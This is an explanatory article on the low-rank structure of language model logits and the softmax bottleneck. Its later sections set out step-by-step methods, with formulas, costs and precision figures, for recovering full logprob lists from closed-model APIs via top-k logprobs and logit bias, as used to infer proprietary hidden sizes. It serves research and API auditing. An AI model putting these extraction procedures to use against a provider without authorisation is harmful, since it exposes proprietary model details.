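# The low-rank structure of language model logits and what it reveals

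## How a language model's scores become probabilities, and what an API shows

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and the model has a fixed vocabulary of them, often 100,000 or more. It computes a score, called a logit, for each token, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The model computes all the scores from a much shorter list of numbers, typically about 4,000, so the scores can't all vary independently. Mathematicians call such a set of scores low-rank.

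This matters because companies sell access to models that they don't publish. A customer's software sends text to the company's application programming interface (API) and gets text back, sometimes with a few probabilities attached. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently showed that low rank lets a customer work out facts about a model that the owner has kept private. Both groups used API queries to infer the length of the short list inside OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

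Providers of closed models usually keep secret the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the size and design of the network, and any instructions they place before the customer's text. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct these hidden instructions. Rivals and attackers could use all this information, while customers, researchers and regulators want to be able to tell whether the model behind an API is still the one they tested. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tried to make that check cheap enough to run every hour.

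### From text to the next token

Suppose the text is "The capital of France is". A tokeniser cuts it into tokens and replaces each with its number in the vocabulary. The network, nearly always a transformer, passes these numbers through a stack of layers and produces a vector of d entries for the last position, where d is the hidden size.

The network then normalises this vector. In root-mean-square normalisation, one of the two usual schemes, it divides each entry by the square root of the average squared entry. For example, the vector (3, 4) has an average square of 12.5 and becomes roughly (0.85, 1.13). The resulting vector always has length √d, which is 64 when d is 4,096. Many models then multiply each entry by a learned number and may add another (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025, *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*). The result is the final hidden state, h.

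The model multiplies h by the output matrix W to get the vector of logits, z = Wh. W has d columns and one row for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary. Papers also call it the unembedding, softmax or projection matrix. To compute a token's logit, the model multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of that token's row and adds up the products.

A toy model might have a hidden size of 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens, "Rome", "Lyon" and "Paris", whose rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the text about France produces h = (1, 2), the logits are 1 for Rome, 2 for Lyon and 1 + 2 = 3 for Paris.

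Real models are several orders of magnitude larger. OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has a hidden size of 4,096 and 100,352 rows in W (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, 2026), so W alone has about 411 million entries. The row count can slightly exceed the number of real tokens because engineers pad the matrix to a convenient size. *The COUNT* (2026) gives 100,278 tokens and 100,352 rows for its models. Models with the same hidden size can have different vocabulary sizes. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model of 2023 had 32,000 tokens for a hidden size of 4,096, and the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) lists 196,608 tokens for the same hidden size.

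### Softmax and the common shift

Logits can be any real numbers, positive or negative, so they need converting before anyone can read them as probabilities. The softmax function does this. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_v))

If Rome, Lyon and Paris have logits of 1, 2 and 3, the exponentials are 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09, which add up to 30.19. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives probabilities of 0.090 for Rome, 0.245 for Lyon and 0.665 for Paris.

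If we add 1 to every logit, the exponentials of 2, 3 and 4 are 7.39, 20.09 and 54.60, with a total of 82.07, and the probabilities are again 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. Adding the same constant to every logit, called the common shift, multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which the division cancels. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, give (30, 28) and (29.875, 27.875) as an example of two different logit vectors with identical probabilities. In exact arithmetic, nobody could use the model's probabilities or its choice of tokens to tell such vectors apart, although rounding inside a real computer complicates this.

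APIs that report probabilities usually report their natural logarithms, or logprobs. In the example these are −2.408 for Rome, −1.408 for Lyon and −0.408 for Paris. Each is the original logit minus 3.408, the logarithm of the total 30.19. A full list of logprobs is therefore the list of logits, all shifted by the same amount, so the differences between tokens are unchanged.

Subtracting the mean removes the shift. The logits (1, 2, 3) have mean 2 and become (−1, 0, 1). The shifted logits (2, 3, 4) and the three logprobs also become (−1, 0, 1). These centred logits are the most that anyone can recover from probabilities in exact arithmetic. Someone who sees only some of the logprobs can compute the gaps between those tokens' logits, but needs the whole list to find the mean.

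### Picking a token

The software serving the model then uses these probabilities to choose one token. It can sample, which picks "Paris" about two times in three, or it can use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. It appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the process for the next one. A 200-token reply therefore involves 200 vectors of logits, and the user sees almost none of them.

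Temperature controls how random the sampling is. The software divides all the logits by the temperature T before applying softmax. At T = 2 the toy probabilities flatten to 0.186, 0.307 and 0.506, and at T = 0.5 they sharpen to 0.016, 0.117 and 0.867. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Changing the temperature never changes how the tokens rank by probability.

### What an API lets the user see and change

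Few APIs would return 100,000 numbers for every token. They commonly offer top-k access instead, returning logprobs only for the k most likely tokens. OpenAI's API allows a k of up to 20, according to its *Create chat completion* reference page, though support for the settings differs between models. These logprobs have everyday uses. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), models rate statements from 0 to 5, and the logprobs of the six digits give the whole distribution of ratings from a single query. Estimating that distribution by sampling would take many queries.

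The logit bias setting lets users change the logits. The user names some tokens and a number for each, and the software adds each number to that token's logit before it picks a token. OpenAI allows values from −100, which in practice bans a token, to 100, which in practice forces it. Developers use the setting to block unwanted words or to keep output in a fixed format.

Adding a bias to a token's logit also changes what top-k access reveals. With k = 2, a user of the toy model sees Paris and Lyon but not Rome. If the user adds 3 to Rome's logit, the logits become 4 for Rome, 3 for Paris and 2 for Lyon. The API now returns Rome first, with a logprob of −0.408, and Paris drops to −1.408.

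That only works if the API calculates its logprobs after adding the bias, and some software calculates them before. According to its user guide, vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, can return either "raw" logprobs, calculated before any adjustment, or "processed" logprobs, calculated after all adjustments. It returns raw logprobs by default. The same choice determines whether temperature affects the reported numbers.

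Methods for extracting information from a model depend heavily on which of these things the API permits. The table shows what each level of access would reveal about the toy model, with greedy decoding and k = 2.

| Grade of access | User's bias | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| All logits | none needed | 1, 2, 3 |
| Top-k logprobs that the bias affects | +3 on Rome | "Rome"; Rome −0.408, Paris −1.408 |
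| Top-k logprobs that the bias doesn't affect | +3 on Rome | "Rome"; Paris −0.408, Lyon −1.408 |
| Tokens only, with a bias | +3 on Rome | "Rome" |
| Logprob of the chosen token only, no bias | not available | "Paris"; Paris −0.408 |

For closed models, the top row is mostly a teaching example. Carlini and colleagues call it a strawman and knew of no production model that offered this access. Anyone can get it with a model whose weights are public, and researchers use such models to check their methods against a known answer.

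OpenAI's API offered the second grade of access when the two groups ran their experiments, with k = 5 and biases on up to 300 tokens at a time. OpenAI restricted that access before Carlini and colleagues published their attack. Carlini and colleagues also considered a much tighter version of this grade, in which the API returns one logprob and the only permitted bias is −1. Even this version leaks some information, because lowering one token's score makes all the others slightly more probable, by an amount that depends on how probable the lowered token was.

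At the third grade, the bias can still change which token the API returns, as the table shows, but it can't reveal a hidden token's logprob. At the fourth, the user sees only the returned token, with no numbers, but can still adjust the bias to find the point at which that token changes. In the toy model, "Rome" overtakes "Paris" once its bias passes 2, which is the gap between their logits.

Ellis and colleagues assume the last grade, where the user can't adjust a bias and sees a logprob only for the token the model produced. They think most commercial providers now work this way. Not all do, since Chauvin and colleagues found in 2025 that 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to several hundred models, returned between 5 and 20 logprobs.

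### Rank, subspaces and singular values

Three ideas from linear algebra come up constantly in this work, and three short vectors are enough to illustrate them:

(1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1), (1, 1, 2)

The third vector is the sum of the first two, so it adds no new direction. The rank of a set of vectors is the number of independent directions in it, which here is 2. The rank of a matrix is the rank of its rows, which always equals the rank of its columns.

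A subspace is the set of all vectors you can make by scaling and adding some starting vectors. These three vectors produce a plane through the origin of three-dimensional space, containing every vector whose third entry is the sum of the first two. For example, (1, 2, 3) lies on the plane but (1, 2, 4) doesn't. If you know the plane, you can work out the third entry of any vector on it from the first two. The toy model's logits lie on this plane whatever the prompt, and a real model's logits likewise lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions.

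Rank is fragile in practice because a tiny error can change it. If rounding turned the 2 in the last vector into 2.01, the three vectors would be strictly independent, with rank 3. Singular values deal with this by measuring how much of a matrix lies along each of its independent directions. A matrix with the three original vectors as its rows has singular values 3, 1 and 0. Their squares add up to 10, as do the squares of the matrix's entries. Of that total, 9 lies along the direction (1, 1, 2), 1 along (1, −1, 0), and none along the direction perpendicular to the plane. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

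With the 2.01 in place, the singular values are about 3.007, 1 and 0.003. All three are now nonzero, but the third is obviously a rounding error and the other two are not. To judge this systematically, Carlini and colleagues order the singular values from largest to smallest and find the largest ratio between neighbours. Here the first ratio is about 3 and the second about 300, so they would cut after the second value and report a numerical rank of 2. For real models the errors are larger than one might expect. Many run in bfloat16, a number format with roughly three decimal digits of precision, and Ellis and colleagues note that a matrix of their logprobs practically always has full rank in the strict sense.

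## Why the scores lie in a small subspace

The three-token model produced logits on the same plane for every prompt. Any model that computes its logits as z = Wh has a restriction of this kind, because of how a matrix multiplies a vector. The product is the first column of W times the first entry of h, plus the second column times the second entry, and so on:

z = h_1·c_1 + h_2·c_2 + … + h_d·c_d

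The columns c_1 to c_d are part of the model's weights, so they are the same for every prompt, and only the d multipliers change. Every logit vector is therefore a combination of the same d columns, so all logit vectors lie in a single subspace of at most d dimensions. This is true for any network that produces h, regardless of its design or number of layers.

For OLMo 2 7B, the subspace has at most 4,096 dimensions out of 100,352, or about 4%, so the model's logits satisfy at least 96,256 independent linear equations. The argument applies to one next token at a time, but *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure* (2025) extends the observation to longer stretches of text.

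### What survives softmax

Showing what softmax does to the restriction takes at least four tokens, so this toy model has four tokens and a hidden size of 2. The table gives the model's output matrix and its outputs when h = (2, 1).

| Token | Row of W | Logit | Probability | Logprob | Centred value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.244 | −1.412 | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.090 | −2.412 | 0 |
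| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.662 | −0.412 | 2 |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0.004 | −5.412 | −3 |

The logits satisfy z3 = z1 + z2 and z4 = −z1 for every h. The logprobs satisfy neither equation, because each is its logit plus a common shift, here −3.412. For example, y1 + y2 is −3.824, but y3 is −0.412.

One combination of the two equations does survive. Twice the first minus the second gives

y1 + 2·y2 − 2·y3 − y4 = 0

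The coefficients 1, 2, −2 and −1 add up to zero, so adding the same constant to all four values doesn't change the left side of the equation. With the logprobs in the table, the left side is −1.412 − 4.824 + 0.824 + 5.412, which is 0. Anyone who knows the equation and three of the logprobs can work out the fourth. In general, the logits satisfy v − d independent equations, and softmax normally removes one of them, leaving v − d − 1 for the logprobs.

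Centring, which removes the shift, gives a tidier version of the same fact. It is a linear operation. The centred logits are W̄h, where W̄ is W with each column's mean subtracted from that column, so they fill at most d dimensions too. Statisticians who study proportions call this the centred log-ratio transform:

clr(p)_i = log p_i − (log p_1 + … + log p_v)/v

The set of centred vectors a model can produce is its output subspace, which Finlayson and colleagues call its image. They show that the restriction also applies to the probabilities, under an unusual definition of addition. To add two distributions, you multiply their matching entries and rescale the results to sum to 1. Under that rule, the probability distributions form a vector space and softmax is a linear map onto it.

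Centring needs the whole list of logprobs, but a log-ratio to a reference token r needs only two:

log(p_i / p_r) = y_i − y_r = (w_i − w_r)·h

Here w_i is token i's row of W. The shift cancels in the subtraction, so the log-ratio is linear in h. If token 4 is the reference, the other three tokens have log-ratios 2h_1, h_1 + h_2 and 2h_1 + h_2, which for h = (2, 1) are 4, 3 and 5. We can solve for h from the first two values and then use it to predict the third.

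### Why the count is d + 1

Uncentred logprobs can fill one more dimension than logits. Converting logits to logprobs shifts each vector along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), which generally isn't in the subspace that W produces. It can't be in the toy model, because every logit vector there has z4 = −z1. If h were (0, 0), all four logits would be 0 and all four logprobs would be −1.386, so the logprob vector would lie along this new direction. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) states that, in general, a table of logits has rank at most d and the corresponding table of logprobs has rank at most d + 1.

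It takes d + 1 logprobs to determine the rest, because the unknowns are the d entries of h and the shift. Finlayson and colleagues say that d values determine the others. That count is right for log-ratios, but computing d log-ratios to a common reference takes d + 1 logprobs.

Knowing that probabilities sum to 1 doesn't remove the need for a third logprob, because that condition isn't linear and can have more than one solution. Suppose a user of the toy model knows only that tokens 1 and 2 have probabilities of 0.244 and 0.090. The hidden state (2, 1) gives these values, along with 0.662 for token 3 and 0.004 for token 4. But a hidden state of about (−0.46, −1.46) gives the same probabilities for tokens 1 and 2, with 0.057 for token 3 and 0.610 for token 4. A third logprob would show which hidden state is correct.

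A user can find the output subspace without having W. Any d independent centred outputs form a basis of it, so every other centred output is a linear combination of them. For the toy model, two independent full outputs would be enough to find the subspace's equation.

### Where the idea came from

The rank argument was first used to explain why language models weren't better, before any attacks used it. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) considers a table with a row for every possible context and a column for every token, holding the logarithm of the true probability that the token comes next. A perfect model's logits would match this table, except that each row could be shifted by a constant. The model's table of logits has rank at most d, and the paper proves that shifting the rows changes a table's rank by at most 1. So if the true table has a rank above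 d + 1, the model must get at least one context wrong. This limit, which the paper calls the softmax bottleneck, holds however powerful the network beneath the output matrix is.

Whether this limit on rank matters depends on the rank of the true table, which nobody can measure directly. Yang and colleagues hypothesised that it is high. Their intuition was that small differences in context change the predictions in many different ways. For example, "north" often precedes "korea" in international news but rarely in a textbook on American history. If the rank were low, a few hundred basic patterns would have to account for all such differences, and they found nothing in linguistics that resembled those patterns. Models at the time had hidden sizes in the hundreds, while the rank of the true table could be as high as about 100,000.

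Their remedy was a mixture of softmaxes. The model computes several hidden states for each position, turns each into a probability distribution with the same W, and takes a weighted average of the distributions. Averaging probabilities breaks the linear equations. If the toy model gave equal weight to h = (2, 1) and h = (0, 0), the left side of its equation would be −1.31 instead of 0. Averaging the hidden states before softmax wouldn't help, since the average is another hidden state.

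On Penn Treebank, a small standard collection of newspaper text, the mixture lowered perplexity from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. This was a real gain, but it may not have come from the higher rank, because a mixture also changes other things about a model. Others looked for ways around the bottleneck with less overhead. *Sigsoftmax* (2018), for example, replaced softmax with a different function that needs no extra parameters. But most developers kept a single output matrix and plain softmax, so the equations still hold for most models.

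### Orderings a model can't produce

The bottleneck also limits how a model can rank tokens. We can picture each row of W as a point in d-dimensional space and h as an arrow. A token's logit measures how far its point lies in the direction of the arrow, so the top-ranked token is the one whose point lies furthest in that direction.

In the toy model, z1 − z4 is 2h_1 and z3 − z2 is h_1, so token 3 outranks token 2 whenever token 1 outranks token 4. Of the 24 ways to order four tokens without ties, the model can produce only 10. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) counted 352 feasible orderings out of 5,040 for a random matrix with seven tokens and a hidden size of 3. For real models, the feasible share is extremely small.

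Some tokens might never have the highest logit. Suppose we add a fifth token to the toy model with the row (0.25, 0.5), the average of the other four rows. Its logit is always the average of the other four logits, so it can never exceed the largest of them. Greedy decoding would never produce this token, although sampling could. Researchers call a token unargmaxable if its point lies inside the smallest convex shape containing the other tokens' points.

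This problem seldom arises. A space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions has so much room that nearly all randomly placed points end up as corners of the solid, even when the points greatly outnumber the dimensions. Trained matrices aren't random, but Godey and Artzi report in their review of earlier work that such problems are rare in language models too.

### What the bottleneck costs a model

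Researchers now disagree about whether the bottleneck does much harm, and if so, where. Low rank is almost no obstacle for the single most likely token, since Godey and Artzi proved that a hidden size of 2 is enough to give that token the right probability, to any accuracy, however large the vocabulary. This is plausible because the tokens' rows can be spaced equally around a circle. Pointing h at a token's row then ranks that token first, and lengthening h raises its probability from 1/v towards 1.

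Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, extended the case to the m most likely tokens. They proved that even a randomly initialised output matrix can give accurate probabilities for all m tokens at once, for rather large m, and supported this with experiments on random and trained matrices. They also derived an upper limit on how many probabilities any trained matrix can specify. They concluded that the bottleneck may not significantly limit what language models can do.

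Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, work out the numbers for a simplified case in which k tokens are equally likely and all the others are impossible. The model then needs an arrow along which those k tokens' points are tied for farthest and all the other points are behind them, so the k points must form a face of the solid. With a hidden size of d, the points can be arranged so that every group of up to d/2 of them forms a face, so a hidden size of 2k is enough for any k tokens. For example, a hidden size of 4,096 is enough for any 2,048 tokens in the vocabulary.

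The estimate assumes an ideal W and a network that can produce exactly the right h. Zucchet and colleagues' guarantee allows for small errors in h. It uses random weights and needs a hidden size that grows like k·log(v/k), where k is the number of plausible tokens and v is the vocabulary size. For 1,000 plausible tokens out of 100,000, the logarithm is about 4.6. Either way, the hidden size has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of plausible tokens. Hidden sizes should be ample for most contexts in ordinary text, but less so for a prompt that could continue with almost any name or number.

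The effects of low rank have to appear among the less likely tokens, because once h is set to get the most likely tokens right, it also determines every other logit. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) studied how this affects sampling. Software often discards all tokens below some probability to avoid picking a bad one. This fails if the model has given a bad token more probability than a good one, because any threshold that keeps the good token also keeps the bad one. The paper's method uses W to deduce which tokens might have the wrong probability because of the bottleneck, so it can keep a good token while discarding a more probable bad one.

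*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) also tested Yang and colleagues' hypothesis fairly directly. Izzo took about 84,000 strings from the training data of Pythia, a family of open models, and counted which tokens followed each one. He then looked for the best fit to these distributions with a rank of 2,560, the hidden size of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. He could choose any hidden state for each string instead of having a network compute it. The fit was far closer than that of the largest Pythia, with 12 billion parameters, at the end of training.

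For these strings, rank didn't limit the models' performance. Izzo points out that the test is much easier than training, since Pythia made about 300 billion predictions during training and the low-rank structure might not persist in a larger sample. He also found that the models did poorly on frequent strings with many possible continuations. Zucchet and colleagues would expect this, though they attribute it partly to learning, because such distributions take more training steps to fit and give noisier feedback.

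### The effect on training

Godey and Artzi accept that low rank does little damage to a model's top predictions, but they argue that the main harm occurs during training. After each prediction, training compares the model's probabilities with the actual next token and computes how each logit should change. This signal, the gradient, has v entries, but passing it back through W to the rest of the network reduces it to d numbers.

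Suppose token 2 is the right answer in the toy model when h = (2, 1). The logits should then move in the direction (−0.244, 0.910, −0.662, −0.004), which mostly raises token 2 and lowers token 3. But a change to h can only move the logits within their plane. The part of the desired change that lies in the plane is (−0.410, 0.329, −0.081, 0.410). It raises token 2 much less than it should, and it raises token 4, which should go down slightly. The part outside the plane has 81% of the length of the desired change.

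Godey and Artzi found that GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 lose 95–99% of the gradient's length this way. These percentages overstate the loss a little because the lost and surviving parts are at right angles, so their lengths don't add up to 100%. A 95% loss leaves 31% of the length, and a 99% loss leaves 14%. Still, a randomly chosen subspace of 4,096 dimensions out of 100,352 would preserve about 20%, so trained output matrices seem to do little better than chance. Godey and Artzi calculate that a matrix aligned with the gradient's main directions could preserve much more.

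The output matrix W receives the full gradient, so training can also change the plane. But one training step that updates W and all the hidden states changes the table of logits by a matrix of rank at most about 2d. Godey and Artzi proved that under mild conditions the ideal change has a rank close to v. A mixture of softmaxes doesn't solve this problem, because any function that computes logits from d numbers passes back at most d independent directions of the gradient.

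Eight models of about 2 billion parameters, each trained on 11 billion tokens, show the size of the effect. They shared the same network, with a hidden size of 4,096, but each output matrix was a product of two thinner matrices, which limited its rank to between 32 and 4,096. The full-rank model needed only 700 million tokens to match the final loss of the rank-32 model, a 16-fold speedup. However, no one would build a large model with a rank of 32, and a thinner matrix also restricts the distributions the model can express. In a more realistic comparison, raising the rank from 2,048 to 4,096 increased the average benchmark score by 0.55 points.

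Godey and Artzi ran a second experiment to separate training from expressiveness. They invented a language in which every text is one symbol repeated, which a transformer with a hidden size of 2 could in principle represent perfectly. They then trained a model with a hidden size of 576 on vocabularies of different sizes. It learned the language easily with 1,024 symbols, but with 131,072 it failed at every learning rate they tried. This is good evidence that a model can fail to learn something it has the capacity to express. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the amount of training text stayed the same, so each symbol appeared about 40,000 times in the small vocabulary and only about 300 times in the large one.

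If lost gradient is the problem, giving it another route should help. Godey and Artzi's first attempts, such as pushing W towards orthogonal columns, only slowed training. Their design in *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) worked better. It adds a second output layer that predicts the next token by pointing to an earlier place in the text. At sizes up to 1.7 billion parameters, models with this layer reached the ordinary model's final loss 1.25 times as fast with standard attention, and twice as fast when attention covered only nearby tokens. Some of that gain must come from making copying easier, but predictions also improved for tokens that the model didn't copy. The final distribution is a weighted average of the two layers' distributions, so its logprobs, like those of a mixture of softmaxes, no longer have to satisfy the linear equations.

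## Recovering all probabilities from a few returned ones and a logit bias

A user can recover the logprobs of all 100,000 tokens from an API that returns only five per query, as long as the API calculates them after adding the user's logit bias. The user biases chosen tokens into the top five, reads their logprobs, and uses algebra to remove the effect of the bias. Repeating this with the same prompt and different tokens covers the whole vocabulary.

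*Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao et al., 2023) gave an early version for top-2 access, which takes one call for the most likely token and one more for each of the others. Finlayson et al. and Carlini et al. then worked out faster versions for top-5 access. These methods would work on any model that ends in a softmax, whether or not its logits have low rank. They supply the full lists of logprobs needed to measure the rank.

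### Comparing each token with the most likely one

The most reliable method uses the prompt's most likely token as a reference:

1. Send the prompt without a bias and note the top token's logprob, log p_top.
2. Send it again with a bias of B on k − 1 other tokens, where B is large enough to lift them all into the top k. The API returns these tokens and the reference token, which is still the most likely of the tokens without a bias.
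3. Use the change in the reference token's logprob to correct the other k − 1 logprobs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the next k − 1 tokens.

The correction is necessary because raising some logits also increases the total that softmax divides by, which lowers every logprob by the same unknown amount. If L′ is the logarithm of the new total, a raised token i and the reference token have the logprobs

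log p′_i = z_i + B − L′

log p′_top = z_top − L′

Subtracting the second line from the first removes L′ and leaves z_i − z_top + B. Without the bias, the gap between the same two tokens is log p_i − log p_top = z_i − z_top. Combining these gives

log p_i = log p′_i − B − log p′_top + log p_top

The user either chose each number on the right-hand side or read it from the API. Carlini and colleagues use the same relation, but the version in their paper has the wrong sign in front of B.

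The four-token toy model had logits of 2, 1, 3 and −2. With k = 2, a call without a bias returns token 3 at −0.412 and token 1 at −1.412. To find token 4, the user adds 10 to its logit, which changes the logits to 2, 1, 3 and 8. The API now returns token 4 at −0.010 and token 3 at −5.010, so

log p_4 = −0.010 − 10 + 5.010 − 0.412 = −5.412

This is token 4's true logprob. One more call, with the bias on token 2, would complete the list.

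The method fails for any token that the largest permitted bias can't move into the set the API returns. Finlayson and colleagues assume that no two logits differ by more than this maximum, which was 100 for OpenAI. Carlini and colleagues report that, for most models, 100 was enough to move every token into the returned set on the prompts they used. The method also assumes that the API always returns the same result for the same query, but OpenAI's API didn't always do so.

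### What a full list costs

Each call with a bias gives k − 1 new logprobs, so a full list takes about v/(k − 1) calls. For a vocabulary of 100,000 and k = 5, that is 25,000 calls. The calls don't depend on each other's results, so the user can send many at once. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that 4,096 full lists from a model priced like GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost $512, or 12.5 cents each. Someone who already knows the model's output subspace needs only about d of the logprobs, which takes far fewer calls.

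Most of the cost of each query is overhead. A query needs at least one input token and one output token, and Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo added seven more tokens to each one. The user therefore pays for nine tokens to learn four logits, or 2.25 tokens per logit.

OpenAI's API had once offered a way round this by returning logprobs for every token of the prompt as well as the reply. OpenAI had removed that option, so Carlini and colleagues made the model write a reply they knew in advance. They put a large bias on one token, say "the", and a smaller bias on four others. The model then writes "the the the …", and at each position the API returns the logprobs of "the" and the four other tokens. Each position follows a different text ("The capital of France is", "The capital of France is the" and so on), so a single call gives four logits for each of several prompts. They repeat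 the call with four new tokens each time until they have the logits of all tokens for each of these prompts.

Here "the" is the reference token, and the correction uses the difference between the two biases. The smaller bias has to bring the four tokens into the top five without making any of them more likely than "the". With a ten-token reply, the user pays for 18 tokens and learns 40 logits, which works out to 0.45 tokens per logit, a fifth of the original cost. This only helps someone who wants full lists for many prompts, as Carlini and colleagues did when they measured hidden sizes. They used this version on OpenAI's models.

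### Learning k tokens per call

The reference token takes one of the k places in every answer. We can avoid this because probabilities sum to 1.

Adding B to a token's logit multiplies its odds, p/(1 − p), by e^B. A bias of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7, and a bias of 10 by about 22,000. An example on OpenAI's help page is consistent with this. In a recipe generator that should mention microwaves more often, a bias of 1 on "microwave" often had no visible effect, while a bias of 10 made the word appear too often.

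Finlayson, in *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API*, starts from these odds to recover one token per call, then extends the method to k tokens. The user raises k tokens by B, and the API returns their new probabilities, p′_i, as logprobs. If these add up to S′, all the other tokens together have the remaining 1 − S′. To undo the bias, we divide each raised token's probability by e^B, leave the remainder alone, and rescale everything to sum to 1:

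p_i = e^(−B)·p′_i / (1 − S′ + e^(−B)·S′)

A full list now takes v/k calls, or 20,000 instead of 25,000.

In the toy model, raising the logits of tokens 2 and 4 by 10 gives logits of 2, 11, 3 and 8. The two raised tokens then have probabilities of 0.952158 and 0.047405, leaving 0.000437 for the other two. For token 2, the fraction's numerator is 0.0000432 and its denominator is 0.000482, which gives the correct original probability of 0.090.

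However, the result depends heavily on that small remainder. Suppose the API rounds logprobs to three decimal places and returns −0.049 and −3.049. These correspond to probabilities of 0.952181 and 0.047406, which leave a remainder of 0.000413. The estimate for token 2 is then 0.094, about 5% too high.

A larger bias makes this much worse. At B = 20 the API returns the same two rounded logprobs, −0.049 and −3.049, but the true remainder is about 0.00000002. The user would still calculate a remainder of 0.000413 and conclude that token 2 has a probability of about 0.000005, when its true probability is 0.090.

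This is called catastrophic cancellation. When we subtract two nearly equal numbers, the leading digits cancel and the result is mostly rounding error. Real APIs return more than three decimal places, which allows a larger bias but doesn't remove the problem. At OpenAI's maximum bias of 100, the toy model's remainder would be less than 10^(−42), while the 64-bit numbers that most software uses for such calculations have about 16 significant digits.

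The reference-token method doesn't have this problem because it never calculates the remainder. If the user adds a bias of 20 to token 2 alone, the rounded logprobs are 0.000 for token 2 and −18.000 for token 3. The formula gives 0.000 − 20 + 18.000 − 0.412 = −2.412, which is correct to three decimals. Rounding affects only the three logprobs in the formula, so the total error can't exceed 0.0015.

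A smaller bias would help the k-per-call method, but it might not raise the tokens enough for the API to return them. Carlini and colleagues describe two solutions from others. Justin Chiu's openlogprobs software starts with a low bias and raises it only for tokens that haven't appeared yet. Hayase and colleagues had a rough estimate of each token's logprob and used the negative of that estimate as the bias. A token with a logprob of −12 gets a bias of 12, which brings its probability to about one half, so there is no tiny remainder to calculate.

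Carlini and colleagues also give a general method for users who can't fully control the biases or which tokens come back. Each returned logprob provides one linear equation in the exponentials of the logits. With v − 1 independent equations, the user can solve for all the logits, up to the common shift. Further logprobs improve the precision, because the user can then fit the logits to all the equations.

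### Reading only the most likely tokens

Often a few tokens have nearly all the probability, and a user may not need the rest. For this case, Finlayson describes a variant that lowers the logits of known tokens instead of raising those of unknown ones. Once the bias lowers the top k tokens enough to drop them from the results, the API returns the next k.

If the known tokens have a total probability of K and the user lowers their logits by b, each newly visible token has the original probability

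p_i = p′_i·(1 − (1 − e^(−b))·K)

With a large b, this simplifies to p′_i(1 − K). In the toy model, the first call returns tokens 3 and 1, whose probabilities total 0.906. After the user bans both, the API returns token 2 with a probability of 0.953 and token 4 with 0.047. Multiplying these by the remaining 0.094 recovers their original probabilities, 0.090 and 0.004.

This variant learns the probabilities of k tokens per call and doesn't require a large positive bias. But it still subtracts K from 1, so it loses precision once the known tokens have almost all the probability. It also needs a bias on every token found so far, so with k = 5 and OpenAI's limit of 300 biased tokens, it would have stopped after 305 tokens.

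### One logprob and a bias of −1

In case providers restricted their APIs in response to these attacks, Carlini and colleagues also worked out a method that needs only the top token's logprob and a bias of −1.

Lowering token t's logit by 1 divides its exponential by e, a loss of about 63%. If the token had probability p_t, softmax's total shrinks by a factor of 1 − 0.632·p_t. The top token's logit hasn't changed, so its logprob rises slightly, from y_top to y′_top. Solving for p_t gives

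p_t = (1 − exp(y_top − y′_top)) / (1 − 1/e)

If the user lowers token 2's logit in the toy model, token 3's logprob rises from −0.412 to −0.354. The formula then gives token 2 a probability of 0.089, which differs from the true 0.090 only because of rounding. After one call without a bias, the method takes one call per token, or about 100,000 calls for a full list of probabilities.

Morris and colleagues also used the change in the top token's logprob, but with a positive bias large enough to make the chosen token rank first. They needed the API to return the top two logprobs so that the former top token's was still included. A large bias changes the former top token's logprob enough to measure easily, whereas a bias of −1 may hardly change it.

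For a token with a probability of one in a million, the change is about 0.0000006. Near −0.4, 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.00000003 apart, so the change is about 20 steps and the estimate could be off by several percent. For a token with a probability of one in 100 million, the change is smaller than a single step and may be lost to rounding. Many tokens in a large vocabulary are at least this unlikely after a typical prompt.

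### Measured precision and cost

Carlini and colleagues tested the methods by comparing the recovered logits with the true ones. They measured precision as the average number of bits on which the two agreed. The last column of the table applies their query rates to a vocabulary of 100,000.

| Method | Logprobs returned | Bits of precision | Queries per logit | Queries for a full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
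| Reference token | top 5 | 23.0 | 0.25 | 25,000 |
| k tokens per call | top 5 | 11.5 | 0.64 | 64,000 |
| Bias of 0 or −1 | top 1 | 6.1 | 1.0 | 100,000 |

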